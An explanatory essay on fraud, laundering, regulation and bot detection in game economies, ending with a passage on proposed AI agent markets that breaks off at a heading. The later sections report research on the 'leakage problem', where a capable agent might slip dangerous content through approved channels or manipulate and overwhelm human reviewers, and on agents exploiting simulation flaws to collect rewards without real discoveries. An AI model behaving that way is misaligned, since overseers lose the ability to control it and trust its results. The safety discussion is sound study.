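Bonds and Station Exchange address different parts of the black market. Station Exchange let sellers receive dollars, which gave them a reason to leave the illegal sites, and Sony could protect both buyer and seller. But it also gave everyone on the servers where it ran an official way to turn play into income, which is what attracts gold farmers. Bonds don't pay players in cash, so farmers who want cash stay on the black market. An operator can fully remove farmers' reason to sell illegally only by making farming a legitimate business.

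An operator that legalises the trade gets fewer disputes, some revenue, and a record of sales that it could not previously see. Legal buyers get what they paid for. But the operator now profits when players want to skip parts of the game, so players may suspect it of making those parts tedious on purpose. A tradeable item with a reliable dollar value can also attract criminals, as happened with keys in the shooter Counter-Strike.

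Above all, the operator gives up closure. RuneScape's gold already had a black-market price in dollars before Jagex introduced Bonds, which gave it an official one. A player's wealth in the game could then legitimately depend on their income outside it, and a change in the price of membership could alter what players did with their gold. This may make sense for a company that wants happier customers and fewer credit card thieves, but it would not help an operator that needs to keep outside money from influencing its market.

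## How did fraud pass through game economies, and what did governments do?

In October 2019 the American company Valve stopped players of its shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive from reselling newly bought keys, because it believed criminals were using them to turn the proceeds of fraud into cash. Keys open the locked cases (loot boxes) that players receive, each containing a random "skin", a decorative finish for a weapon. A key costs $2.49 in the game's successor, Counter-Strike 2, according to PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit*.

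Valve also runs Steam, an online games shop with a market where players could sell keys and skins to one another. Keys worked as a currency across that market, according to WIN.gg's *CSGO keys no longer tradable, sellable after latest update*. They suited this role because they were identical, Valve sold them at a fixed price, and anyone with a locked case could use one. The Steam market pays sellers in shop credit, which they cannot withdraw, so players who want dollars use outside websites.

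### From a stolen card to clean money

Apart from the price of a key, the figures in this example are invented:

1. A thief buys a stolen card number.
2. The thief opens a Steam account and uses the card to buy 400 keys for $996.
3. The thief passes the keys to a second account, away from the one that Valve would investigate first.
4. A buyer on an outside website pays $700 for the keys.
5. The cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. The bank that issued the card refunds the $996 and takes it back from Valve, which is known as a chargeback.

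The thief now has $700 from a buyer who knows nothing about the card, and can explain the money as income from selling game items. The 30% discount is the price of converting the stolen funds. The cardholder may take weeks to notice the charge, so the keys could be resold several times before anyone complains.

Card companies' rules usually make the merchant bear the loss when somebody uses a stolen card online. The main exception is a purchase that the card's issuer has confirmed with an extra identity check, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone. In every case below, the cardholder gets a full refund and the thief keeps $700.

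| What happens after the dispute | Card issuer | Valve | Buyer of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve pays and leaves the keys alone | No loss | Loses $996 and a fee | Has paid $700 for $996 worth of keys |
| Valve pays and deletes the keys | No loss | Returns $996 and pays a fee | Loses $700 |
| The issuer had confirmed the purchase | Loses $996 | Keeps $996 | Has paid $700 for $996 worth of keys |

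A key costs Valve almost nothing to make, so if the buyer keeps the keys, Valve loses only the fee and whatever the buyer would otherwise have spent on keys from Valve. Deleting the keys protects Valve's sales but may hurt an innocent buyer.

Criminals could also buy keys with money from other crimes. Nobody would then dispute the charge, so Valve would keep the payment. An operator therefore has a strong financial reason to stop purchases with stolen cards, but much less reason to stop other money laundering. Valve said that fraud networks were using keys to "liquidate their gains". Game Developer explained that the fraud had taken place outside the game and that the networks used the game to move the proceeds.

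The method resembles older card fraud. FATF described a group linked to Western Express, a New York company that exchanged virtual currencies. The group's sellers supplied nearly 100,000 stolen card numbers and other personal details. Its buyers used these to forge cards, bought expensive merchandise and resold it, making about $5 million. Some had to arrange for the goods to be forwarded to another address, whereas a key reaches its buyer in seconds.

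### How Valve broke the chain

Sinclair's *Money laundering prompts Valve to halt CS:GO in-game key sales* reported Valve's announcement that "nearly all" key purchases that ended in a trade or sale were believed to be fraudulent. The headline of Vice's *‘Nearly All’ Counter-Strike Microtransactions Are Being Used for Money Laundering* applied this claim to the game's purchases in general. Suppose players buy 1,000 keys, use 900 themselves and trade 100, 95 of which come from fraud. Fraud then accounts for 95% of traded keys but only 9.5% of all keys. Valve published no counts, so nobody outside the company could tell how much money was involved.

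Valve responded by stopping newly bought keys from leaving the purchasing account, though players could still trade their older ones, as bit-tech's *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale* explained. This broke the chain at step 3. A thief could still convert stolen money by opening cases with the keys and selling the skins, but this was more expensive. A skin must on average be worth less than it costs to get, or everyone would open cases for profit.

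Valve acknowledged that some legitimate users would suffer. It could have made new keys tradeable after a waiting period, but cardholders often have several months to dispute a charge. A key that nobody can trade for months is not much use as a currency, so a wait long enough to stop the fraud would have hurt honest traders nearly as much as a permanent ban on trading new keys.

### Gold sellers and stolen accounts

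Gold farms can also use stolen cards. Many games charge for accounts, and a farm that pays with a stolen card can produce and sell gold until the chargeback arrives. Andrew Gower of Jagex named card fraud, along with bots and gold selling, as a threat to RuneScape's survival, but he gave no figures for what the fraud cost.

Stealing an account is another way to reduce production costs, since its owner has already spent the hours earning the gold. Some owners make this easy by giving their passwords to a power-levelling service. RuneScape account thefts led to at least one police case.

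Valve has locked more than a million Steam accounts that third parties were misusing in connection with gambling, fraud and theft, according to PC Gamer's *Valve comes out swinging against New York lawsuit with rare public statement*. Many of those accounts probably belonged to the people misusing them, so the figure is not a count of victims.

An operator can compensate a victim of theft in two ways. It can create a copy of the stolen item, which leaves the person who bought it from the thief unharmed but increases the supply and slightly lowers the value of everyone else's items. Or it can take the original back from the buyer, who then bears the loss. Valve has introduced trade reversal and a cooldown, a period after a trade during which players can't trade the item again. The cooldown makes reversal fairer because the item can't pass between several innocent players before the victim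 notices the theft.

### The price fall of October 2025

The largest recorded loss of value in Counter-Strike items came from a rule change. Knives and gloves had been the rarest items in Counter-Strike 2, and opening cases was almost the only way to get new ones. On 22 October 2025, Valve let players exchange five items from Covert, the tier below, for one knife or pair of gloves.

Letting players exchange five Covert items for a knife tied the prices of the two together. Suppose a Covert item costs $40 and the average knife costs $500. The comparison uses the average because the exchange gives a random knife. Players can then buy five Covert items for $200 and exchange them for a knife worth more. As they do this, Covert items become more expensive and knives cheaper until the profit disappears, perhaps at $60 and $300. Consistent with this, Dust2.us' *CS2 skins market craters $1.7 billion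 after October 22nd update* reported that knife prices fell sharply while Covert gun prices soared.

Valve briefly limited the damage by making the new knives untradeable, but soon issued a patch that let players sell them. Tom's Hardware's *Ludicrous $6 billion Counter Strike 2 skins market crashes* (2025) reports that the tracking site Price Empire valued all skins at $6.08 billion just before the update and $3.08 billion at the lowest point, a fall of 49%.

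The $3 billion loss, like Castronova's estimate of Norrath's output, is based on applying the latest prices to many goods that nobody was selling, so it doesn't measure how much money players had paid and lost. A player who had found a knife in a case years earlier lost only a gain on paper. But a player who bought one for $500 the day before the update and could then sell it for only $300 lost $200 of real money.

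Prices also partly recovered. *CSTrader* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the market to test AI trading agents in a simulation covering 25 September to 15 November. It reports that a market index fell 58% from its peak to its lowest point, but ended the period only 15.6% below its starting level. If the peak was close to that starting level, the index had roughly doubled from its low by mid-November.

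Esports Legal News' *CS2 collapse no one saw coming* (2025) asked whether players should be protected from such decisions, for instance by a warning about economic risks before an update. A public warning would have informed everyone at the same time, but it would not have prevented the fall. Prices would have dropped as soon as owners read the warning and tried to sell.

### Are skins gambling prizes?

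Governments first intervened in the gambling around Counter-Strike. Some websites let players bet skins, and in September 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against two YouTubers who had advertised such a site without disclosing that they owned it. On 25 February 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve itself over its loot boxes. A group of consumers in Washington state followed in March with a proposed class action to recover players' losses.

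US gambling laws generally require three elements: a payment, an outcome that depends on chance, and a prize. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes* (2026), a closed economy may lack the third, because an item that players cannot transfer, sell or cash out is arguably not a prize, however rare it is. The law firm stresses "arguably" because games lawyers share this interpretation but the courts haven't settled it. New York argues that Valve's keys are the payment, and that Valve turns skins into prizes by letting players sell them.

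In May 2026 Valve asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared loot boxes to packets of baseball cards and argued that skins have only "subjective and aesthetic value" and are not "something of value" under New York law. That is hard to reconcile with the prices people pay, but the legal definition depends on whether a skin counts as money, property or something exchangeable for either. Valve licenses skins to players without giving them ownership. This could help it argue that skins are not property, but it also weakens the comparison with baseball cards, which belong to whoever buys the packet.

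New York had proposed that Valve stop players from transferring items. Insider Gaming reported that Valve refused, saying players should be able to sell an unwanted item just as they can sell a physical card. The state wants the court to bar Valve from selling loot boxes in New York and to award damages of three times Valve's profit from them. Germany's rules address chance instead, and Valve had to let players there see what is in a case before they open it.

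### QQ coins and the yuan

Chinese officials worried that game money might compete with the national currency. The internet company Tencent introduced QQ coins in 2002 as tokens to pay for its online services. By the time the South China Morning Post published *Virtual coin makes its mark on the real world*, Tencent's messaging service QQ had more than 224 million active users. The article describes a woman who had spent some of her coins on a fur coat for her virtual pet.

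Other people used Tencent's coins outside its services, to gamble, shop online and pay for phone sex, according to Mail & Guardian's *China cracks down on ‘virtual money’* (2007). They could also sell the coins for cash on the web. A public prosecutor, Yang Tao, said the coin was challenging the yuan's status as China's only legitimate currency. A central bank official called virtual money a cause for concern and promised new rules. Tencent replied that the fears were exaggerated.

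When a customer buys a QQ coin, Tencent receives yuan that it can spend. If shops also accept the coin, the customer can spend it too, so more money circulates than the central bank has allowed for. Tencent could increase the amount further by giving coins away.

The World Bank's *Funny money* quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the real-money trade was worth $2 billion a year. That was about 15 billion yuan, or roughly 0.05% of China's annual output in 2007. The prosecutor was right that people were using QQ coins as money, but the amounts were too small to threaten the yuan.

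In February 2007, several Chinese ministries ordered websites to stop customers from using credits to buy real goods, and barred users from trading virtual currency for real money. The ministries did not say in the order whether the authorities had confirmed any misuse. A year later, China's tax authorities ruled that people who resold virtual money at a profit owed income tax on it, so one part of the government was taxing a trade that others had prohibited.

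China's Ministries of Culture and Commerce issued a second order in 2009. Finextra's *China bans use of virtual cash for trade in the wider economy* reports that people could spend virtual currency only on virtual goods and services from its issuer, that minors could not buy it, and that the police would punish gambling with it. Tencent promised to do more against the underground trade in its coins, which Finextra described as booming. This suggests that the 2007 ban on selling coins for cash had not worked.

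Koster pointed out in *China Hasn't Banned Gold Farming* that the second order covered people who used virtual currency to buy real things. Many readers had taken it for a ban on gold farming, but a gold farm's customers use real money to buy virtual currency. Of the ECB's two links, China had concentrated on what virtual currency could buy. That link is also easier to police, because a shop that accepts QQ coins has to advertise the fact, while two people selling coins to each other do not.

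Tencent kept selling QQ coins for its own services, and the coins did not become a rival to the yuan. The orders may partly explain this. But in the following years Chinese consumers also gained convenient ways to pay in yuan by phone, including Tencent's own WeChat Pay, so they had less reason to use QQ coins for other purchases.

### How South Korea drew the line

South Korea's law focused on how players obtained their game money. In 2006 the country had a scandal over Sea Story, an arcade gambling game whose winnings players could exchange for cash. Parliament then amended the Game Industry Promotion Act to ban the business of exchanging game winnings or arranging such exchanges. A government decree specified which game money the ban covered, chiefly money won by betting or by chance.

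Prosecutors tried to apply the ban to two people who had bought and resold Aden, the currency of the role-playing game Lineage. The Supreme Court upheld their acquittal in December 2009, because players earned Aden mainly through time and effort. Lineage's operator could still close accounts for trading Aden under its own terms.

In 2012 the Korean government extended the decree to game money and items produced with unauthorised programs, under somebody else's identity, or as a business. Ordinary players could still sell their items, and the large Korean item exchanges stayed open.

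The Korean approach spares honest players, but it is harder to enforce than a ban on all sales. Coins earned by bots are identical to coins earned by people, so an exchange has to rely on the seller's behaviour or the operator's records to tell them apart. China made its rules to protect its currency, and South Korea made its rules to suppress gambling and, later, industrial farming, so neither country was trying to keep game economies closed for their own sake.

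### The warning of 2014

In 2014, FATF considered only fully convertible virtual currencies a significant risk for money laundering or terrorist financing, because criminals have to be able to move value into and out of the formal financial system. This partly supports the view a regulator might hold that a closed currency needs no attention because criminals cannot turn it into cash.

But FATF also warned that a black market can make a closed currency convertible. It noted that operators generally punish people who use such markets by ending their membership or confiscating their money, and that several exchanges were converting World of Warcraft gold anyway. FATF's list of non-convertible currencies also included QQ coins, which people had been selling for cash for years. A regulator that exempted currencies based on their official terms would therefore have missed at least two well-known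 black markets.

Game money is still an awkward way to launder large sums, because a game's operator records every transfer and can confiscate the money. The whole trade in gold and power-levelling was worth about $3.0 billion in 2009, so a launderer with hundreds of millions of dollars would have been conspicuous. FATF's main example of laundering was Liberty Reserve, a Costa Rican payment service with its own virtual currency, which prosecutors accused of moving more than $6 billion in criminal proceeds. Liberty Reserve did not check its users' names, and it would hide their account numbers for 75 cents.

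### Who lost, and how much?

Players probably suffered the most widespread harm. They lost accounts to thieves, paid for gold that never arrived, and bought knives shortly before Valve made them less scarce. Most individual losses were presumably small, but the victims often had no bank or insurer to compensate them. The $3 billion fall in the value of skins far exceeds any documented loss from theft, but most of it was on paper.

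Operators paid for chargebacks and for staff to deal with complaints, a heavy burden for Sony before it opened its exchange. They also damaged their own products to limit fraud, as Jagex did with its trade limit and Valve did on a smaller scale with keys. The New York lawsuit may cost Valve more than any fraud, because the damages would depend on its profits from every loot box, including those sold to satisfied customers.

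Payment firms were better off because they could pass most losses from stolen cards back to merchants, but they still had to handle disputes, replace cards and refund the fraudulent purchases they had approved themselves. There are no good estimates of what game fraud cost them. The thieves could have used the same card numbers elsewhere, so blocking trade in a game may move the loss to another merchant without reducing the total.

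The effects on the wider economy seem to have been slight. QQ coins did not displace the yuan, and the Counter-Strike crash did not set off a financial crisis. One likely reason is that banks did not accept the game's knives as collateral or hold them as reserves, so a fall in their price did not force anyone to sell other assets. The game economies were open enough for stolen money to enter and for billions of dollars in paper wealth to disappear overnight. The damage was limited mostly because these economies were small and few outside institutions depended on them.

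## Can an operator detect trades paid for outside the game?

A ban on selling farmed gold, whether in a licence agreement or in South Korean law, works only if somebody can tell which gold came from a farm and which transfers were sales. Operators have plenty of data. In Lineage, for example, the server's log records when and where each event happened, which character acted, and who else took part. Operators can usually read players' chat and see which internet addresses they connect from too. But they cannot see the payment, and a seller on a trading website who uses the name of a character in the game may not be the person who plays that character.

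One-sided trades are too common to be much help in finding trades paid for outside the game. Kim, Yang and Kim (2017), in *Crime Scene Re-investigation*, studied stolen accounts in Aion, another Korean role-playing game. The thieves never received anything in the game for what they transferred, but ordinary players also received nothing in 81% of their trades. Flagging every one-sided trade would implicate many ordinary players, so an operator has to look for patterns across many trades or for signs that a program is playing.

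### Farmers, merchants and bankers

Gold-farming groups usually divide their work among three kinds of characters. Farmers, often bots, kill monsters and gather materials. Merchants sell the resulting items to other players for game money. Bankers store the money until a customer has paid for it.

This arrangement protects the group's stock by quickly moving earnings away from the farmers, who play most conspicuously and are the most likely to lose their accounts. But dozens or hundreds of characters then send goods to the same few accounts and hardly trade with anyone else, whereas groups of friends tend to trade in all directions. Kim, Yang and Kim traced money from stolen Aion accounts to characters belonging to gold-farming groups.

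### Finding the sellers in Lineage

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, used this difference to estimate real-money trading in Lineage. They had about 6 million transactions from April 2015 to June 2016, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They chose the server where real-money trading seemed most active and drew a network of its trades for each week. Each character or warehouse was a point, and a link between two points meant that goods had passed between them.
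2. An algorithm divided the network into communities whose members traded mostly with one another.
3. They sorted the communities into five types by shape, using measures such as size and how far the links were concentrated on a few members.
4. They compared how the members of each type played, what they earned in the game and how much they paid the operator, and labelled the types as sellers, buyers or neither.
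5. They counted trades between seller and buyer communities as real-money trades.

| Shape of community | Number | Share of trading characters | Share banned for using bots | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One giant community | 1 | 10% | 10% | Buyers |
| Large stars | 19 | 37% | 66% | Professional sellers |
| Small stars | 732 | 33% | 23% | Less organised sellers |
| Chains | 104 | 16% | 11% | Traders, treated as sellers |
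| Small isolated groups | 471 | 4% | 8% | Ordinary players, left out |

In a star, most members trade only with one or a few central characters, as farmers do with a banker. The bans support labelling the large stars as farming groups, since these stars contained 37% of the characters but, on these figures, about 70% of the banned ones.

The other seller labels are less certain. Members of the chains made money by buying items cheaply and reselling them in player-run shops. Lineage charges a duty on characters that do this more than 40 times a week, so each character passed its whole stock to the next one when it reached the limit. They may well have sold their profits for cash, but the operator had banned them only slightly more often than it had banned the buyers. The small stars could include innocent groups, such as a guild that keeps its shared goods on one character.

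To check their estimates, Lee and colleagues collected listings from ItemBay and ItemMania, which received about 90% of the traffic to Korean sites where players trade game items for real money. The weekly number of suspected sales correlated with the number of listings at 0.47. Neither trades within communities nor trades between communities in general correlated significantly with the listings. The method had therefore detected something connected to the outside market, although the correlation accounts for only about 22% of the week-to-week variation. Some mismatch was inevitable, because a player may pay in one week and collect the goods in the next.

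Suspected sales made up 5% of all transactions. Using the websites' prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that real-money trading in Lineage was worth about $60 million a year, a quarter of the game's annual sales. Like a black-market price, this estimate measures how much trade leaks out of the economy as a whole. The comparison with the websites cannot confirm that any particular character is a seller, which an operator needs to know before banning somebody.

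### Recognising bots by how they play

In *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016) tried to classify individual characters as bots or humans. They used 88 days of logs from Aion in 2010, covering 49,739 characters, of which the operator had identified 7,702 as bots. About 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items a day, while a human could hardly harvest 1,000. Most bots stayed in the same party for over four hours, whereas most humans left within two hours and 20 minutes. Bots also took part in fewer kinds of social activity.

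The best classifier combined 62 such measures and was right about 96.06% of the characters. That was a good result for its time, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 15% of the sample were bots and labeling every character human would have been right 84.5% of the time. The classifier missed about a quarter of the known bots, though 95.6% of the characters it flagged were on the ban list. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the list was incomplete, so some of the other flagged characters may have been bots that the operator had not yet caught.

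### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

Suppose a game has 100,000 accounts and 1% of them belong to farmers. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share in most games. A test that is right 96% of the time for both groups would flag 960 of the 1,000 farmers. It would also flag 4% of the 99,000 honest accounts, which is 3,960. The share of flagged accounts that really belong to farmers is:

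960 ÷ (960 + 3,960) = 19.5%, or about one in five

The result depends heavily on how common farmers are and on which kind of mistake the test makes.

| Test, applied to 100,000 accounts | Farmers among accounts | Farmers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 96% of the time for both groups | 1% | 960 | 3,960 | 20% |
| The same test | 15% | 14,400 | 3,400 | 81% |
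| Finds 74% of farmers, flags 0.6% of honest accounts | 1% | 740 | 594 | 55% |
| Two independent 96% tests that must agree | 1% | 922 | 158 | 85% |

The third row uses roughly the error rates implied by Kang and colleagues' results. If only 1% of all accounts were bots, nearly half of the accounts their classifier flagged would still not be bots. The last row is optimistic because two tests are rarely independent. Both tests might flag a person who plays for 16 hours a day and repeats the same task.

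### Detection in 2025 and 2026

*A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting groups of bots, developed at NCSOFT, the Korean company behind Lineage and Aion. The system records each character's position once a minute and looks for four or more characters that move together throughout a session. It learns which areas players visit one after another, so it can treat a village and a distant hunting ground as close if players often teleport between them. This helps it keep a bot in its group when the bot dies, revives in the village and returns to the hunt.

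A cheaper version has been running since late 2024, and the framework now covers seven games. In *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested it on past logs from two of them. At the strictest setting, the company confirmed, by its own criteria, 91% of the groups the framework found in one game and 85% in the other. A looser setting put about three times as many characters into groups, but the confirmed share fell to 84% and 80%. The company nearly always uses the strict setting because wrongful bans are expensive to deal with. These figures don't measure how many farms the system misses, especially those whose bots work alone.

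Trade records can then add evidence against the suspected groups. Their members often bought items at abnormally high prices, a common way to transfer game money disguised as a purchase. In 79–81% of the groups with such purchases in one game, and 70–75% in the other, at least two members had paid the account that received the most. For random groups of the same size, the figures were 1–2% and 17–18%.

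AI can also help review suspects. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, grouped characters that had gained levels at nearly the same pace, then asked the language model GPT-4o to remove any that looked human. It removed between 34% and 46% of the suspects in three games. The remaining characters in each group were more likely to share login details, which suggests that the model removed the right ones. But Son and Kim did not check how many of the removed characters were innocent.

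The company leaves the final decision to people, partly because players have challenged bans in court. A reviewer must be able to explain why an account looked suspicious, and a map of four characters walking the same route all day is easier to defend than a score from a neural network.

Farmers can use AI too. According to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Botting*, bots and the defences against them have progressed from simple scripts to machine learning. Some bots are still crude. GamesRadar+'s *After report on MMO's bot problem, players bait piles of "clankers"* describes Old School RuneScape players who typed "how many" and got the same answer from crowds of bots at once. Bots that used a language model could easily vary their answers.

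The best recent test of such agents, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026), ran six agents based on language models on specially prepared websites rather than in games. Some got past every anti-bot defence tested, but combining details of the agents' network connections, web requests and browsers distinguished all six from humans. Attempts to disguise the agents often made them easier to spot. A game operator might find similar technical traces, but farmers would have more reason than these agents' developers to remove them. Better AI could also make a bot's play and conversation less distinctive, though the farm would still have to collect the gold and deliver it.

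### Why many bans do not prove success

The 237,923 bots that Jagex banned from Old School RuneScape in October 2017 came to about 7,700 a day. If farmers replaced every banned bot, the number active at any time would be roughly:

bots banned per day × average number of days before a ban

About 7,700 bots were active at once if the average bot survived for one day, and about 230,000 if it survived for 30 days. The ban count is therefore consistent with either a minor nuisance or a game full of bots. Jagex admitted that some bots "do slip through our net". It also proposed making players finish certain quests before they could use activities and shops popular with bots, which would make each replacement account more work to prepare.

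The October 2017 figure is equivalent to about 54,000 bans a week. The weekly average was over 67,000 in early 2024, according to Jagex's *Bots* (2024), and about 82,000 in 2025. Either better detection or more bots could explain the rise. When a source close to Jagex's new owner told the Financial Times that bots were "part of the RuneScape ecosystem", Jagex responded with its ban count, PC Gamer reported. But if bots were a permanent part of the game, we would expect the count to stay high year after year.

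A better measure would be how much a bot earns before its ban. In early 2024, Jagex was removing 900 billion gold from Old School each week, or about 13 million per banned account. That was worth less than $7 at the black-market price of 2021–22. But this counts only the gold the accounts still held when they were banned, and a well-run farm would already have sent most of its gold to a banker.

Bans in 2026 ran at about 280,000 a week until early June. They are more convincing as evidence because Notebookcheck reported that prices rose for items that bots had been gathering.

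### How sellers adapt

The simplest way for farmers to respond to detection is to play less. Many farmers in Lineage's large stars had short playing times, which Lee and colleagues interpreted as a way to avoid bot detection. Detection can therefore raise the cost of gold even when it catches nobody. If a bot that harvested 5,000 items a day cuts back to a human's 1,000, the farm needs five times as many accounts to gather the same amount.

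Sellers also reorganise. On Lineage's newer servers, many small groups competed for customers, while a few very large groups dominated the older ones. Some groups had branches and sub-branches, so the operator could find one branch without exposing the rest.

A third option is to send gold by a different route. Bots can avoid a system that looks for suspicious meeting places by sending goods through the mail, as Park, Lee and Kim point out in *Show Me Your Account* (2019). They therefore tracked changes in each character's wealth, which are harder to hide because the gold has to end up somewhere. Their model found 98% of the bots in a sample from Aion, and 92% of its flags were right. But these figures imply that about half of the sample were bots and that the model flagged roughly 9% of normal players. If only 1% of accounts were bots, about one flag in ten would be right. They accepted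 false flags because they wanted a list of suspects for further checks, not automatic bans.

They also considered it an advantage that a neural network is hard to understand, since farmers cannot easily learn which behaviour triggers it. NCSOFT designs its newer systems to be understandable, so that staff can justify a ban. As a compromise, the company shows reviewers the evidence but keeps its exact criteria secret.

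Sellers can also switch from gold to services, which involve no transfer of goods to trace. In the competitive game League of Legends, customers let a stronger player use their account to improve its ranking. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) proposes detecting this from changes in how the account plays, and says that no earlier study had tried to do so from that game's match records alone. Even if the method works, it would show only that somebody else had probably used the account, not whether that person was paid.

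## How closed are the AI agent markets proposed and built so far?

Most experimental markets researchers have built for AI agents are simulations. Their money buys nothing outside the experiment and many of their goods are invented, so they are more closed than RuneScape or EverQuest ever were. The markets researchers propose for regular use would be much more open. Agents would book real hotels, reserve real laboratory time and, in some versions, spend money that people can exchange for dollars.

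### Google DeepMind's sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect an agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody plans one. They think it would be vast and probably permeable.

"Virtual Agent Economies" treats whether an economy was planned and how permeable it is as separate questions. Early proposals for AI sandboxes were planned but permeable, and an unplanned market could end up partly sealed, for instance if people and AI systems found it hard to do business with each other.

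They consider a fully impermeable sandbox "useless" as a working market, but suggest that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in one first, though low-risk sectors may not.

For a working market, they propose partial insulation through a special currency for agents. But they also consider letting companies buy it with ordinary money, to give their agents a budget for computing or for actions in the real world. In the ECB's terms, the currency would then be one-way, or two-way if companies could change it back. They want these exchanges regulated, perhaps with some human oversight, and the insulation would depend mostly on these controls. If anyone could exchange any amount at any time, a separate currency would offer little more protection than dollars.

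Even strict limits on exchange would not prevent every loss. Suppose a company has put $5 million into agent currency to pay for next month's deliveries. If the currency collapses, the company cannot pay for them, even though nobody has converted any currency back into dollars.

How far such trouble spreads depends partly on how much economic activity passes through the market, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. The estimated value of Counter-Strike skins halved in October 2025 without causing a financial crisis, probably because few outside institutions depended on them. A similar fall in the value of an agent market's currency would be far more serious if agents used it to arrange a large share of a country's freight.

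An agent market can affect the outside world even if its currency can't be exchanged for anything outside the market. In one example, an agent pays a robot to do a job nearby, and the robot buys information from an online agent to judge whether the price is fair. The robot would still move around in the real world, and bad information could send it to the wrong job.

A company could keep its own agents in a sealed market, but it would lose customers, and the risk of a crash would hardly fall if its competitors stayed connected. This supports the claim that no single actor controls permeability. A planned boundary would therefore require many companies to coordinate.

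### The leakage problem

Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, several of the same researchers described what such a boundary might look like (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025). They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform, could first appear as a group of agents with different skills. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them by running code, and a fourth compile the report. A market would make such groups easier to form because agents could buy the skills they lacked, so its boundary would have to contain dangerous abilities as well as financial trouble.

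The proposed insulation rules would separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways. A person would check an agent's code, payments and messages before they could affect a real system.

They accept that full insulation would give robust protection, but think it would make the market less realistic. They prefer a permeable sandbox whose designers define, monitor and control every channel, and recommend it for both testing and regular operation.

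This creates what they call the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but an agent could misuse any channel that makes this possible. Leaks in games come from players trading against the operator's intention, whereas here the operator opens the channel on purpose, and something dangerous might pass through it inside an approved message or program.

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human checks would be enough, since a highly capable system might manipulate or overwhelm the reviewers. Even without manipulation, a market that produced 10,000 messages, payments and programs a day (an invented figure) would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days if each item took two minutes to check. A complicated program would take longer than that to understand.

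The paper also proposes defences other than insulation. Each agent would run in its own sandbox within the larger one. Owners would have to verify their legal identity before their agents could trade, and this would also cover any agents that those agents created. Circuit breakers would slow or pause trading when activity looked abnormal. The operator would hide the details of its monitoring from the agents, much as NCSOFT keeps its exact criteria secret from bot farmers.

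Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any single defence to suffice. They rely on the defences failing for largely unrelated reasons, so that whatever gets past one is likely to be stopped by another. That assumption is demanding, because a very capable agent might defeat several defences, and a fault in shared software could disable them together. The researchers suggest building prototypes for narrow, controllable uses first.

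### Money backed by computing power

The most detailed discussion of what agents would use as money is in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI is making hypotheses almost free to generate, while experiments remain slow and expensive. It therefore proposes markets in which agents trade ideas and data and compete for scarce laboratory time.

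Such a market would be hard to seal because simulations cannot fully replace experiments, and agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them earn a reward without making a real discovery. Requests for experiments would have to go out to real laboratories, and the results would have to come back in.

The paper considers three kinds of money:

- Ordinary currencies would involve delays and regulation, which could slow down large numbers of tiny payments.
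- Volatile digital assets might be too unstable for planning long projects.
- "Stablecredits" would be tied to a standard unit of computing power or energy. Tomašev and colleagues think these may be the most natural choice, because all AI research needs computing power, but they want to see different combinations tested.

Stablecredits would belong to the agents' market but would be hard to keep there. If a credit always bought an hour on a computer that normally rents for, say, $2, it would be worth about $2 to anyone who needed that computer. Similarly, a RuneScape Bond has value because it replaces a payment that players would otherwise make in real money.

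The paper proposes another asset that would have value outside the market, a tradeable voucher for agents that develop a treatment for a neglected disease. An agent could use the voucher to get priority access to publicly owned computers or exchange it for other resources.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend much stricter sandboxes for research in which AI systems try to improve AI. Agents in these sandboxes would have no web access and could not acquire computing power independently. Stablecredits would be a poor currency there, because every successful trade would increase an agent's claim on computing power.

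The boundary would be tighter for sensitive data than for money. An outside agent could ask a hospital to analyze its patient records. The hospital's own agent would run the analysis on a secure computer and return only a summary, without the records themselves or details that might identify patients.

Controls at one institution may not help if users can go elsewhere. The paper suggests screening the DNA sequences that agents order from automated laboratories, but acknowledges that someone could make a dangerous sequence on an unregulated desktop DNA printer. It also proposes building security hardware into the printers, which would again require many manufacturers to cooperate.

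### Restaurants that do not exist

Designers of simulated markets hardly need to consider what to let out. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market created at Microsoft, in which assistant agents represent invented customers and service agents represent invented businesses. For example, a customer might want a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The assistant searches for restaurants, asks their agents about the menu and parking, receives proposals, and pays for an order, but no real money or food changes hands.

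Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers only when the search function worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All of them favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

The market is closed because its restaurants and payments are fake. One of its design goals was to avoid "walled gardens", so any agent can find and contact any other, but only inside the simulation. The software communicates through ordinary web requests, as commercial platforms do, partly so that agents can work with existing systems. Anyone can use and modify it for free. An operator could presumably open the market by connecting similar software to real restaurants and a payment service.

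### A price war and a seller with many names

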